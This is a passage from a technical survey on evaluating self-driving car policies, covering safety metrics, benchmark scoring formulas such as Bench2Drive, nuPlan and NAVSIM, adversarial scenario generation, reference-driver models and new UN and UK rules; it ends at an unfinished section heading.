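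Passengers might recognise the computer because it never speeds, so being recognisable is not necessarily a fault. Ratings of comfort, trust or perceived safety are more useful for deciding what to change, and they may not match passengers' guesses about whether a human or a computer is driving. Passengers are also poor judges of how the car affects other road users, because they feel the braking but may not see the driver behind. Someone in a following car could rate that better.

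Expert ratings are easier to collect in bulk because raters can judge planned paths from recordings. Waymo's end-to-end driving benchmark, which focuses on rare situations, uses such ratings. *SimWAM* (2026) describes the benchmark's two measures, a rater feedback score and the average displacement error. Using both makes sense because raters may like a planned path that differs from the one the recorded driver took. But a rating of one short path cannot show how the car would drive over a whole trip.

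The driving people prefer is likely to contain fewer mistakes than realistic driving. Montali and colleagues observe that some entrants designed their models to avoid collisions, which people prefer but which removes a real part of human driving. Cornelisse's error-free policy is the extreme case, and any passenger would presumably choose it over one that reproduces human errors. Preference and realism are more likely to agree on jerk or following distance. A developer can check this by having people rate the simulated drives that the numerical measures cover, excluding crashes, and comparing the two rankings.

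### What to report together

1. The target: which drivers the policy should resemble, and how the developer filtered and smoothed their recordings.
2. Displacement along and across the direction of travel, averaged over all runs as well as for the best one.
3. Divergences for speed, acceleration, jerk and inverse time to collision, with the bins and the formula. The divergence between two halves of the human data belongs beside them.
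4. Rates of lane changes and hard braking, with the number of events, and the delay before the car brakes or accelerates.
5. The realism score with its year, its three group scores and the score of the replayed recording on the same scenes.
6. Collisions and road departures, separately from all of the above.
7. Ratings from passengers or other road users, with the number of people and a comparison with human drives, before anyone claims that the car feels human to ride in or drive beside.

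## Scoring safety in simulation

A collision rate of 2% of simulated runs means little unless the reader knows how long each run lasted, what counted as a collision and how the other cars behaved. Benchmarks also combine several such measures into one score, and they differ in which mistakes they penalize most.

### Counting failures

A collision occurs when the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another road user or an object. The car leaves the road when part of it crosses the edge of the drivable area, and it commits a red-light violation when it crosses the stop line on red. Researchers use different thresholds. Kuefler and colleagues counted a car as off the road only when it was more than a metre outside the outermost lane marking, whereas RAIL's binary penalty began 10 centimetres past the edge.

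The share of runs with a collision also depends on how long each run lasts. A policy that crashes once every 100 seconds on average will collide in about 10% of ten-second runs and 26% of thirty-second runs. A high crash rate can go unnoticed in a small test, since 220 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true rate of about 1.4% per run.

### Near misses and severity

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they give more information per hour of simulation. The usual measure is time to collision. nuPlan calculates it by projecting every vehicle forward at its current speed and direction, and penalises the ego vehicle if a collision is less than 0.95 seconds away. This does not detect tailgating when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed. If a car is three metres behind a lorry and both are travelling at 25 m/s, the time to collision is infinite, although the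 car would reach the lorry's current position in 0.12 seconds.

Kuefler and colleagues counted hard braking to estimate how often dangerous situations arose, but a policy that fails to respond to danger also brakes rarely. A better measure for such a policy is the deceleration the car would need to stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, which is v²/(2d) at speed v and distance d. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres from the obstacle, needs 5.6 m/s², whether or not it brakes.

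For crashes that do happen, the standard measure of severity is the change in each party's velocity on impact. If two vehicles collide head-on or from behind and stay together, the ego vehicle's velocity changes by

Δv = closing speed × m_other / (m_ego + m_other),

where m is mass. Two equal cars closing at 10 m/s each change by 5 m/s. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at the same speed, the car changes by only 0.5 m/s and the pedestrian by 9.5. A developer who calculates severity for the ego vehicle alone would therefore record the second crash as trivial. Few driving studies report severity at all, though the self-play experiments with 30 minutes of human driving did.

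### Deciding who was at fault

Simulators usually assign fault by geometry. Under nuPlan's rule, the ego vehicle is at fault if its front hits something or if it hits a stationary road user or object. A side impact is its fault only if it was straddling lanes or outside the drivable area. If another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is stopped, the collision doesn't count.

Such a rule is reasonable in log replay, where other cars cannot respond to the ego vehicle and often run into the back of it. But it ignores the cause of the collision. A policy is not counted at fault if it cuts in just ahead of a lorry, brakes and is hit from behind, or if it is hit after stopping in the middle of a junction. At a roundabout, a car that fails to give way but keeps to its lane may be hit in the side without being counted at fault.

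At-fault collisions can fall while total collisions rise, as happened when Cornelisse and colleagues anchored self-play to ten minutes of human driving. The extra crashes could be artefacts of replay, or the policy may have started driving in a way that makes other cars more likely to hit it. Finding out which would require watching the runs or repeating them with reactive traffic, so a developer should report both at-fault and total collisions.

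### How log replay inflates collisions

The rule-based controller in the first GAIL driving study crashed about as often as GAIL, probably because the surrounding traffic was replayed from recordings. Kuefler and colleagues tried to prevent unrealistic crashes by making a replayed car leave its recorded path and brake if it was about to hit the ego vehicle from behind and IDM gave a braking rate above 2 m/s². This didn't help when the ego vehicle changed lanes beside a replayed car that did not make room. The controller's target gap of only half a second behind the car ahead may also have contributed.

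Running a rule-based controller through the same scenes is a useful check. If it collides in 5% of them, a policy's 6% collision rate is little evidence of how well the policy drives. Subtracting the controller's rate from the policy's doesn't work, because the controller and the policy may get into different conflicts. Replay also doesn't always exaggerate the danger. In Koeberle and colleagues' roundabout tests, the GAIL policy collided about twice as often with reactive cars as with replayed ones.

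### Bench2Drive's driving score

Bench2Drive tests end-to-end policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator in which other cars react. It has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long with one staged hazard, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). The driving score over n routes is

(1/n) Σᵢ RCᵢ · Πⱼ pᵢⱼ,

where RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completes and each infraction j multiplies the result by a penalty factor p. *SafeDrive* (2026), which describes an end-to-end planner, lists the factors in use:

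| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting anything else | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to give way | 0.70 |
| Taking over four minutes to get through the hazard | 0.70 |

Distance driven off the road doesn't count towards completion. CARLA also has a 0.70 penalty for driving too slowly, but Bench2Drive leaves it out and reports speed separately as "efficiency". The choice matters when comparing papers. For example, the planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 with the penalty and 73.9 without it. A second measure, the success rate, is the share of routes the car finishes in time without any infraction.

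A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A car that drives half the route without infractions and then stops permanently scores 50. The ranking therefore rewards stopping before the difficult part. More generally, a car that has completed a fraction R of its route without infractions gains by stopping if the expected penalty factor for the rest is below R. At 90% of the route, stopping gives a higher expected score if the chance of hitting a vehicle in the last tenth is above one in four.

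*SimLingo* (2025), which presents another end-to-end policy, says that this incentive arises only on long routes and not on Bench2Drive's short ones. With a single hazard, the formula can create the opposite incentive. A car that stops halfway scores 50, while one that continues, hits a vehicle and finishes scores 60, so the score favours driving on even when a crash is certain. Hitting a pedestrian and finishing scores 50, the same as stopping safely halfway. The success rate counts all of these runs as failures, so it doesn't favour any of them over the others.

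Other tests built on CARLA calculate the score differently. *Safety2Drive* (2025) divides route completion by 1 plus the sum of the penalties, which are 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. The first car would score 100/2.1, or 48, so it would still rank below the one that stopped.

### nuPlan and NAVSIM

nuPlan's closed-loop score for one scene is

C · A · D · M · (5·progress + 5·TTC + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort) / 16.

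The four factors in front multiply the terms in brackets, so the score is 0 if any of them is 0. C is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, and A is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. D falls if the car drives against the traffic, and M is 0 if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance the human drove. Each term in brackets ranges from 0 to 1, and TTC stands for time to collision.

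NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan while other road users follow their recordings. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for its first version:

NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·comfort + 5·progress) / 12,

where NC covers at-fault collisions and DAC staying on the drivable area. Version 2 adds gates for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC), a lane-keeping term and a second comfort term:

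NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·progress + 5·TTC + 2·lane keeping + 2·comfort₁ + 2·comfort₂) / 16.

It also cancels a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This removes many penalties caused by labelling errors, but it also means that an imitating policy isn't penalised for copying a real violation.

These formulas give very different scores to the same driving. In the table, any aspect of the driving not mentioned is perfect, and distance is relative to the benchmark's own reference.

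| Driving | Bench2Drive | nuPlan | NAVSIM 1 | NAVSIM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, half the distance | 50 | 84 | 79 | 84 |
| Full distance, one red light run | 70 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Full distance, one at-fault crash with a vehicle | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

nuPlan and NAVSIM treat a crash far more severely than Bench2Drive does, and slow driving more leniently. None of the formulas takes account of how severe a crash with a vehicle was. Averaging over scenes then hides the crashes again. A nuPlan average of 90 could come from perfect driving in nine scenes and a crash in the tenth, or from a car that never crashes but covers only 68% of the human's distance.

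NAVSIM's second version also introduced *pseudo-simulation*, which tests whether a policy can recover from a mistake without the cost of a full simulator:

1. Score the policy's plan from the recorded position, as before.
2. Restart the policy from several nearby positions, with camera images rendered in advance, and score a new plan from each.
3. Give most weight to the restarts closest to where the first plan would have taken the car.

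A policy that plans well from the recorded position but cannot recover when started half a metre to its left now loses points. But the policy never revises a plan while carrying it out, so pseudo-simulation cannot show errors building up over a long drive. Some papers apply the version 2 formula to the recordings without the restarts, so readers need to check which score a paper reports.

### Does open-loop error predict closed-loop driving?

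The standard evidence against relying on open-loop scores comes from Dauner and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the planner with the best open-loop score on nuPlan did badly once it had to drive. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best planners in open-loop tests. But AD-MLP, a network of this kind, is last on the *Bench2Drive* leaderboard with a driving score of 18.

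In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) looked for a better open-loop measure. They tested 82 variants of the end-to-end planner Transfuser on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, and calculated each measure's correlation with the driving score. The best existing measure had a correlation of 0.61, and one designed in earlier research to predict success had a correlation of only 0.22.

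Their own measure gives more weight to situations in which the policy is unsure. They run the network several times on the same input, each time with a random part of it switched off, and take the variance u of its outputs. The measure is then

Σₜ βₜ · E[u^γ · ℓₜ],

where each ℓₜ is an ordinary error, such as the squared difference from the human's steering, βₜ is its weight and γ sets how much uncertainty matters.

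Suppose policy A has an error of 0.10 in 98 easy frames and 1.00 in two hard ones, while policy B has an error of 0.12 in all 100. The average error is 0.118 for A and 0.120 for B, so A looks slightly better. If u is 0.1 in the easy frames and 1 in the hard ones, and γ is 1, the weighted error is 0.030 for A and 0.014 for B. B's error is now about half of A's, which is the right ranking if crashes happen in the hard frames.

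The new measure had a correlation of 0.69 with driving score, up from 0.61, so the paper's "13%" improvement is relative. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for less than half of the variation in driving score. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80 but required more computation. All 82 variants share one basic design, and many are the same network with 10–30% of it switched off while driving. Sorting good policies from these deliberately damaged ones is easier than ranking several good ones.

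Aich and colleagues also tried the measure on two small robot vehicles. One drove short indoor courses with traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path, where the weighted error tracked every outcome best. The other, a modified radio-controlled car, drove longer routes on a pedestrian plaza, where the weighted error predicted success best but the plain error tracked the driving score better. The team leaves full-size cars to future work.

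Wang and colleagues found a much closer match between NAVSIM's first score and Bench2Drive's, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. For the distance between planned and recorded paths, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the figures in their table give −0.14. Neither of these last two values differs reliably from zero.

The result of 0.90 is encouraging but easy to overinterpret, because the eight planners range from an old, weak model to recent strong ones, and newer models tend to do better on everything. The ranking was less reliable near the top, where *SafeDrive*'s planner came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive despite having the best collision score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalty for driving too slowly, but the protocol they used excludes that penalty. Progress predicted the driving score better than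 NAVSIM's collision measure did (0.83 against 0.45), partly because the collision scores hardly varied.

The two studies' results also differ on NAVSIM's score, which in Aich and colleagues' tests did worse than the uncertainty-weighted error. Together, the results support using a NAVSIM-style score to discard weak policies early, but choosing between two strong policies still requires a closed-loop test.

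### How Bench2Drive's protocol can mislead

Closed-loop tests also have faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the software that runs and scores Bench2Drive and found that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. The two models with the highest comfort scores, UniAD and VAD, stood still for almost half the time and had the lowest driving scores.

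Part of the cause was faulty code. It assumed ten measurements a second when CARLA records twenty, which doubled the measured jerk, and it compared turn rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made them seem 57 times too high. Almost any movement therefore counted as uncomfortable. The benchmark also scored comfort second by second, so every second a car was stuck counted as comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the code and scored each hundredth of the route instead, and the correlation between comfort and standing still fell to 0.06. Driving well had seemed to require driving harshly under the original score, but with the corrected score they could no longer detect that trade-off among models driving at similar speeds.

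A second fault affects the driving score itself. Many models output a path, and Bench2Drive's default controller turns it into steering. But the controller sometimes ignores the path and steers towards the next point on the route, in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. This can rescue a model that is drifting out of its lane, or cancel a swerve around an obstacle. The route points were also much further away than in training, with a median distance of 65 metres for UniAD instead of 5. The table gives driving scores on a ten-route subset that developers often use:

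| Model | Default | Model steers for itself | Route points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant 5 m/s, no sensors | 48.6 | – | – |

A car that follows the route at 5 m/s without using its sensors scores within five points of two widely cited models. VAD's seven-point gain could be chance because it was measured on only ten routes, but UniAD's drop is too large to be chance. On all 220 routes with both corrections, UniAD scores 37.6 and VAD 46.2, whereas the public leaderboard ranks UniAD higher. Of the eight models tested, only these two use the default controller, so its steering fault does not affect the strongest recent scores.

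### Do the benchmarks still separate good policies?

NAVSIM's first version leaves little room for planners to improve their scores. Xiaomi's camera-based planner, at 95.3, already outscores the human driver. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, every planner scored at least 99.9 for comfort, and collision scores ranged from 97.8 to 99.5. The planner with the lowest collision score still lost about four times as many points as the one with the highest, so failure rates are more informative than scores this close to the maximum. Version 2 leaves a little more room, with a best score of 90.1 in the same comparison.

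nuPlan's ordinary validation scenes are in a similar state. With replayed traffic, less than three points separate Xiaomi's DriveRL, at 95.2, from the rule-based PDM-Closed. InterPlan's handcrafted scenes leave far more room, since even *ExecDiffuser* scores only 38 on them.

Bench2Drive separates weak policies from strong ones well, but the best are close to its limit. In Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' tests, TFv6, a descendant of Transfuser, scores 94.5, and PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert with direct access to the simulator's data, scores 96.6. Wang and colleagues found that the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs, so a single run cannot establish a two-point difference. Some policies also vary more than others. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) repeated one emergency-braking route three times. PDM-Lite drove identically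 each time, while the speed of Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning, varied by 3 m/s.

The success rate leaves more room for improvement than the driving score. TFv6 has a driving score of 94.5 but completes only 86% of routes without an infraction, failing about 31 of the 220. Results differ even more between types of hazard. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the planner PLUTO scores 100 for passing parked obstacles and 13 for passing roadworks, with five routes of each type.

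Bench2Drive's test routes also run through towns used in training, so a high score doesn't show that a policy can drive somewhere new. A newer CARLA benchmark, Fail2Drive, addresses this by pairing 100 familiar routes with 100 unfamiliar ones (*Expand-and-Prune*, 2026).

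## Testing on selected and generated scenarios

Suppose a car cuts in and brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 drives, and a policy crashes half the time when this happens. A developer who simulates 10,000 ordinary drives has a 37% chance of never encountering the hazard and a 61% chance of seeing no crash from it.

Even when a test includes hard scenes, the average failure rate hides how often a policy fails in them. If 3% of scenes are hard, and a policy fails in 20% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is about 1.6%. Halving its failures in the hard scenes lowers the overall rate only to 1.3%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. Developers therefore also test on scenes selected or created for their difficulty.

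### Selecting hard scenes from recordings

Bronstein and colleagues, who trained Waymo's city-driving policy with a version of GAIL, built a classifier to find difficult scenes:

1. Simulate an existing planner in recorded scenes.
2. Have people mark any moment when a realistic collision or close call occurred.
3. Label the moments within three seconds of each event 1, and all other moments 0.
4. Train a network to predict the label from the scene, showing it scenes with events more often because they are rare.

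The training data contained 145,000 trajectories, of which 5,600 had a collision or close call. Waymo collected it at least three months before the test data, to keep the two sets separate. The classifier scores each new scene from 0 to 1, and the researchers used these scores to pick 8,436 easy, 7,148 medium and 2,401 hard scenes from the 82,198 in the test data.

All the policies succeeded less often on harder scenes, and so did the recorded expert, who sometimes missed the planned route. A policy's score on hard scenes is therefore best compared with the expert's score on the same scenes. Cloning did worse than adversarial training at every level of difficulty, and the gap was largest on the harder scenes. Adding a cloning term to adversarial training helped on scenes of average and high difficulty, but it made little difference on the easiest scenes and may have hurt slightly, so a developer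 who tested only on those might have dropped it.

In the later Waymo study by Lu and colleagues, cloning failed more often on the scenes the classifier rated hardest than on the full range, while the policy trained with cloning and a reward failed about equally often on both. The classifier learns which scenes were hard for one planner, so it can miss scenes that are hard for a policy with different weaknesses. Cornelisse and colleagues found their 200 hardest scenes by counting how many other paths cross the car's own. This method doesn't depend on any planner, but it misses dangers that involve no crossing, such as a lorry braking ahead.

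Hard subsets can also become too small to be informative. Only 302 of Bronstein and colleagues' hard scenes offered a route that the expert had not taken. With a success rate of 80%, the margin of error for that many scenes is about 4.5 percentage points.

### Holding out recordings and places

A policy can do well on a test scene because it trained on something nearly identical. Bronstein and colleagues put all of a vehicle's driving from one day in either the training set or the test set, so that no test scene came from a drive used in training. Both sets still came from San Francisco, so the results give little evidence about other cities. SHAIL's test on an unseen recording had a similar limit, since the recording came from the same roundabout as the training data. Testing whether a policy can handle a new junction requires leaving every recording of that junction out of the training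 data.

Even a recording left out of training can reveal what the human driver did. When Bronstein and colleagues withheld the route from their best policy, it still followed the expert's route without a crash or other failure in 72% of scenes that offered a choice of routes. When they scored the same policy against a different route, which it also hadn't received, its success rate was 20%. They attribute the difference to clues such as the movements of the other cars, which had made room for the expert. Part of the difference may also arise because the expert was following the fastest route, which is probably the one most drivers take. Either way, a test that uses only the expert's route overstates how well a policy can follow directions.

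### Generating dangerous scenes

Recordings contain only the dangers that happened to occur while someone was recording. Pal and colleagues create new ones with the same diffusion model that serves as their planner. The model learned from nuPlan to generate paths for the ego vehicle and its neighbours together. Guiding the ego vehicle's path towards safe driving makes the model a planner, and guiding a neighbour's path towards conflict creates an adversary. A test works as follows:

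1. The researchers choose a recorded scene and one car to be the adversary, such as a car slightly ahead in the next lane.
2. The diffusion model generates the adversary's path in 20 denoising steps. When little noise is left, an energy function shifts the path towards the chosen manoeuvre.
3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration that a real car could produce.
4. The planner under test drives the ego vehicle. IDM drives the other cars, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements.
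5. The process repeats from the new positions, so the adversary and the ego vehicle can respond to each other.

For a cut-in, the energy is the average squared distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane, so reducing it moves the adversary into that lane. For braking, it is

E = (1/τ) Σₖ max(s(k) − k·v\*·Δt, 0)²,

where τ is the number of steps in the path, Δt the time between them, s(k) the distance the adversary has covered by step k, and v\* a target speed that falls gradually. If the target is 5 m/s and the planned path covers 16 metres in two seconds, the car is 6 metres too far along, and that step adds 36 to the sum.

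At junctions, the energy favours a short time to collision. Aiming the adversary at the ego vehicle's current position can cause abrupt crashes that no planner could prevent. Pal and colleagues instead aim it at where the ego vehicle will be a moment later, which gives the planner more chance to react.

They tested Diffusion Planner and their own planner on 25 nuPlan scenes in which the adversary both cut in and braked. Their planner has a redesigned network for combining paths with information about the scene.

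| | Diffusion Planner | Pal and colleagues' planner |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score without adversary | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| nuPlan score with adversary | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| At-fault collisions without adversary | 4% | 4% |
| At-fault collisions with adversary | 23% | 26% |

Pal and colleagues conclude that the stronger planner on standard benchmarks can be less robust, but their results are weak evidence for this. A difference of three percentage points is less than one scene out of 25, and on the full nuPlan test sets neither planner was clearly better at this training size. Their side-by-side comparison of individual scenes is more informative. When the adversary cut in or braked, both planners braked without trying to steer around it. Both struggled at junctions, where braking alone could not resolve the conflict.

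To check plausibility, the researchers measured how far the adversary's speed, jerk and accelerations differed from those in normal driving. The deviations were 0.38 and 0.36, similar to those of SafeSim, an earlier scenario generator. This check can detect a car that jumps sideways, but it can't determine whether, or how often, a real driver would cut in at that moment and then brake. People could judge that by viewing generated scenes mixed with recorded near misses, much as Waymo's labellers decided which simulated collisions were realistic.

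The choice of scenes and planners also limits the results. Pal and colleagues selected the scenes by hand, using criteria they had fixed beforehand, and acknowledge that they cannot rule out unintentional bias. Both planners are closely related to the model that generated the adversary, so the test doesn't show how a different kind of planner would perform.

### Turning test crashes into an everyday rate

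A 23% collision rate among adversaries is not a forecast for ordinary driving. To make such a forecast, the developer needs to weight each test by how common its situation is on the road. This is called importance weighting:

weight = share of real drives with the situation / share of tests with it.

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all tests that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of tests.

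If a hazard occurs in 1 of 10,000 drives but in 1 of 10 tests, each crash in a hazard test gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If the policy has five such crashes in 1,000 tests, their weights add up to 0.005, and dividing by 1,000 gives 5 crashes per million drives. The 100 hazard tests alone give the same answer, since the policy crashed in 5% of them and 5% of 1 in 10,000 is 5 in a million. It would take about a million randomly chosen drives to see five such crashes. But with only five crashes, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.6 to 11 per million.

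This estimate covers only crashes caused by the hazard. The 900 ordinary tests each have a weight of about 1.1, so a single crash among them would add roughly 1,100 crashes per million drives. Even with no crashes in these tests, the rate in ordinary driving could be as high as about 3,300 per million. Everything other than the over-sampled hazard therefore still needs a very large test.

The estimate is also proportional to the assumed frequency of the hazard. If the hazard really occurs in 1 of 2,000 drives, the rate is 25 crashes per million drives, and if it occurs in 1 of 50,000, the rate is 1 per million. Running more simulations does not correct an error in the assumed frequency. To measure a frequency of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20%, a developer would need around 100 cases, or about a million recorded drives.

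The crash estimate depends on how severe the hazards are as well as how often they occur. Suppose half of the 100 hazard tests are close cut-ins, with four crashes, and half are gentle ones, with one crash. If only a tenth of real cut-ins are close, the policy's crash rate per cut-in is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%, about half the original estimate. Weighting the results this way cannot account for a hazard that never appears in the tests.

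This makes scenes selected from recordings easier to use than generated ones. A developer who sorts recordings with a classifier knows what share of them falls into each level of difficulty. Nobody knows how often drivers behave like Pal and colleagues' adversary, so collision rates measured against it can help compare planners or find faults but can't predict crashes per mile. If no real driver would create a scene, its correct weight is zero. Training a policy to handle it could even do harm, for instance by teaching the car to brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts slightly.

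### Reference drivers as a pass mark

Some collisions in a hazard test are impossible to avoid, so a policy should not have to avoid them all. Testers usually put a model of a human driver in the same situation and require the policy to do at least as well. *Collision Avoidance Testing* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes how Waymo uses such a model to assess its cars in conflicts that other road users start.

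UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains a simple model of a reference driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s². If the other car is travelling 20 km/h slower and holds its speed, the reference driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid hitting it. A later amendment added a second model, which starts to brake gently before the situation becomes critical.

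Waymo's NIEON model represents a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. It models when such a driver would respond and what evasive action they would take. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared it with Waymo's driving system in simulations based on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They used 16 conflicts in which another road user did something sudden and dangerous:

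| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system prevented only two more collisions than NIEON. The injury result is stronger, because Waymo's system left less than half as much injury risk as NIEON and did better in every conflict. NIEON is also a demanding standard, since no real person is always attentive. But all the researchers worked on Waymo's own system, and 16 conflicts from one suburban area cannot represent the full range of dangers.

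The comparison also doesn't measure how well a driver avoids conflicts in the first place. Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON starts each conflict with the speed and position that Waymo's system had chosen. Any caution or excess speed in the automated car's approach to a junction therefore affects NIEON's result too, and a car that often gets into conflicts could still pass by reacting quickly.

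### Waymo's ReD model

Waymo (2026) introduced a more detailed reference driver called ReD, which can also show how a driver avoids getting into a conflict. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research behind it. The model treats driving as an attempt to avoid surprises, and a crash as a very unwelcome surprise. At each moment the simulated driver does the following:

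1. Estimate the other vehicle's position and speed from how large it looks and how fast it appears to grow. Growth below a certain rate goes unnoticed.
2. Imagine many possible paths for that vehicle, favouring those that follow the rules of the road until the vehicle starts to break them.
3. Add up the surprise that the current plan is causing. Continue with the plan until the total reaches a threshold.
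4. Once it does, consider a limited number of new plans and choose the one with the best expected outcome. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, the car ahead braked suddenly while both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart. The simulated driver needed 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds for the surprise to build up and 0.2 seconds to move to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

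Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that enters the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a car that turns into the driver's path at a junction. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those measured for people in a driving simulator. Like those people, the model avoided most collisions when the other car had first stopped at the line, but often crashed when the other car had not stopped. This is good evidence that the model generalises, though only 26 people drove each version of the junction.

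Waymo describes ReD as fully automated, which could allow it to run on thousands of scenarios, but the published model is not yet that general. Schumann and colleagues programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation, and each test involved only one other vehicle, which did not react to the driver. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can examine these limits.

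Waymo also calls ReD a model of a "careful and competent" driver, but Schumann and colleagues fitted it to the behavior of ordinary participants. The model leaves out distraction, though distraction may explain why about a tenth of the participants crashed without reacting when the turning car did not stop. ReD is therefore closer to a typical attentive driver than to an especially good one.

### Which collisions count as unavoidable?

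When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most people in the simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. By this standard, an automated car could crash in most such runs and still pass. Yet many of these crashes were physically avoidable. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans cut its collision rate to 52%, and removing its uncertainty about the other car's path eliminated the collisions.

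Swerving early isn't always the right choice for a policy. Schumann and colleagues point out that it worked here only because the oncoming car kept going. If that car had returned to its own lane, the same swerve could have caused a crash. A fair test would therefore include both versions of the scenario and give the policy no advance indication of which one it faces.

An automated car doesn't have to move a foot between pedals and can compare far more plans than a person can, so a human reference driver is best used as a minimum standard. Where no combination of steering and braking could prevent the crash, the developer can still compare how severe it is. NIEON prevented 10 of the 16 collisions and made five of the others less severe.

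### "Careful and competent" in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act does not define it as a specific crash rate or reaction time. Gardner (2026) writes in *UN automated driving regulation* that Britain still needs secondary legislation and guidance to complete the system.

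The new UN rules use almost the same standard, a "competent and careful" human driver. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that countries approved them in two votes on 24 June 2026. One vote was under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The other was under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but has no such mutual recognition.

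The version under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the vote.

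The rules do not specify how to measure a competent and careful driver. A draft amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, and explain their choice. It does not rank these approaches. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance could be adopted in March 2027. Until regulators have judged some real applications, two manufacturers could meet the same legal standard with quite different pass marks.

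### Tuning to a known list

If developers know the test scenes, they can improve their scores without making the car safer in other situations. A policy might learn to brake for a car that cuts in from the left at 60 km/h, because that scene is in the test, and still fail when a car cuts in from the right.

The UN rules reduce this risk by not prescribing fixed test procedures. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. But this gives manufacturers considerable influence over which evidence regulators see and makes their results harder to compare. China plans to add standard test scenarios to the UN approach in its own mandatory standard, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). Shared scenarios would make results easier to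 compare, but developers could tune their systems to them.

A regulator could publish the types of hazard it tests but keep the exact speeds, gaps and locations secret, and change them for each test. Developers can take a similar precaution. Bronstein and colleagues left collisions, road departures and route failures out of their training objective, so their policy could not optimise those measures directly. But a penalty for collisions might have made the policy safer. A developer who adds one needs a separate set of hard scenes that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions of the policy.

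## Checking simulator results against road tests

A policy can pass every hard scene in a simulator and still drive badly on a real road, because the simulator only approximates the car and its surroundings. The simulation-to-road gap is the difference between a policy's measured performance in simulation and on real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two ways it can mislead developers. If the simulator is too easy, the policy passes there but fails on the road, which gives developers false confidence. The simulator can also add problems of its own, causing false alarms that lead engineers to spend time on faults the real car doesn't have.

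### Where the gap comes from

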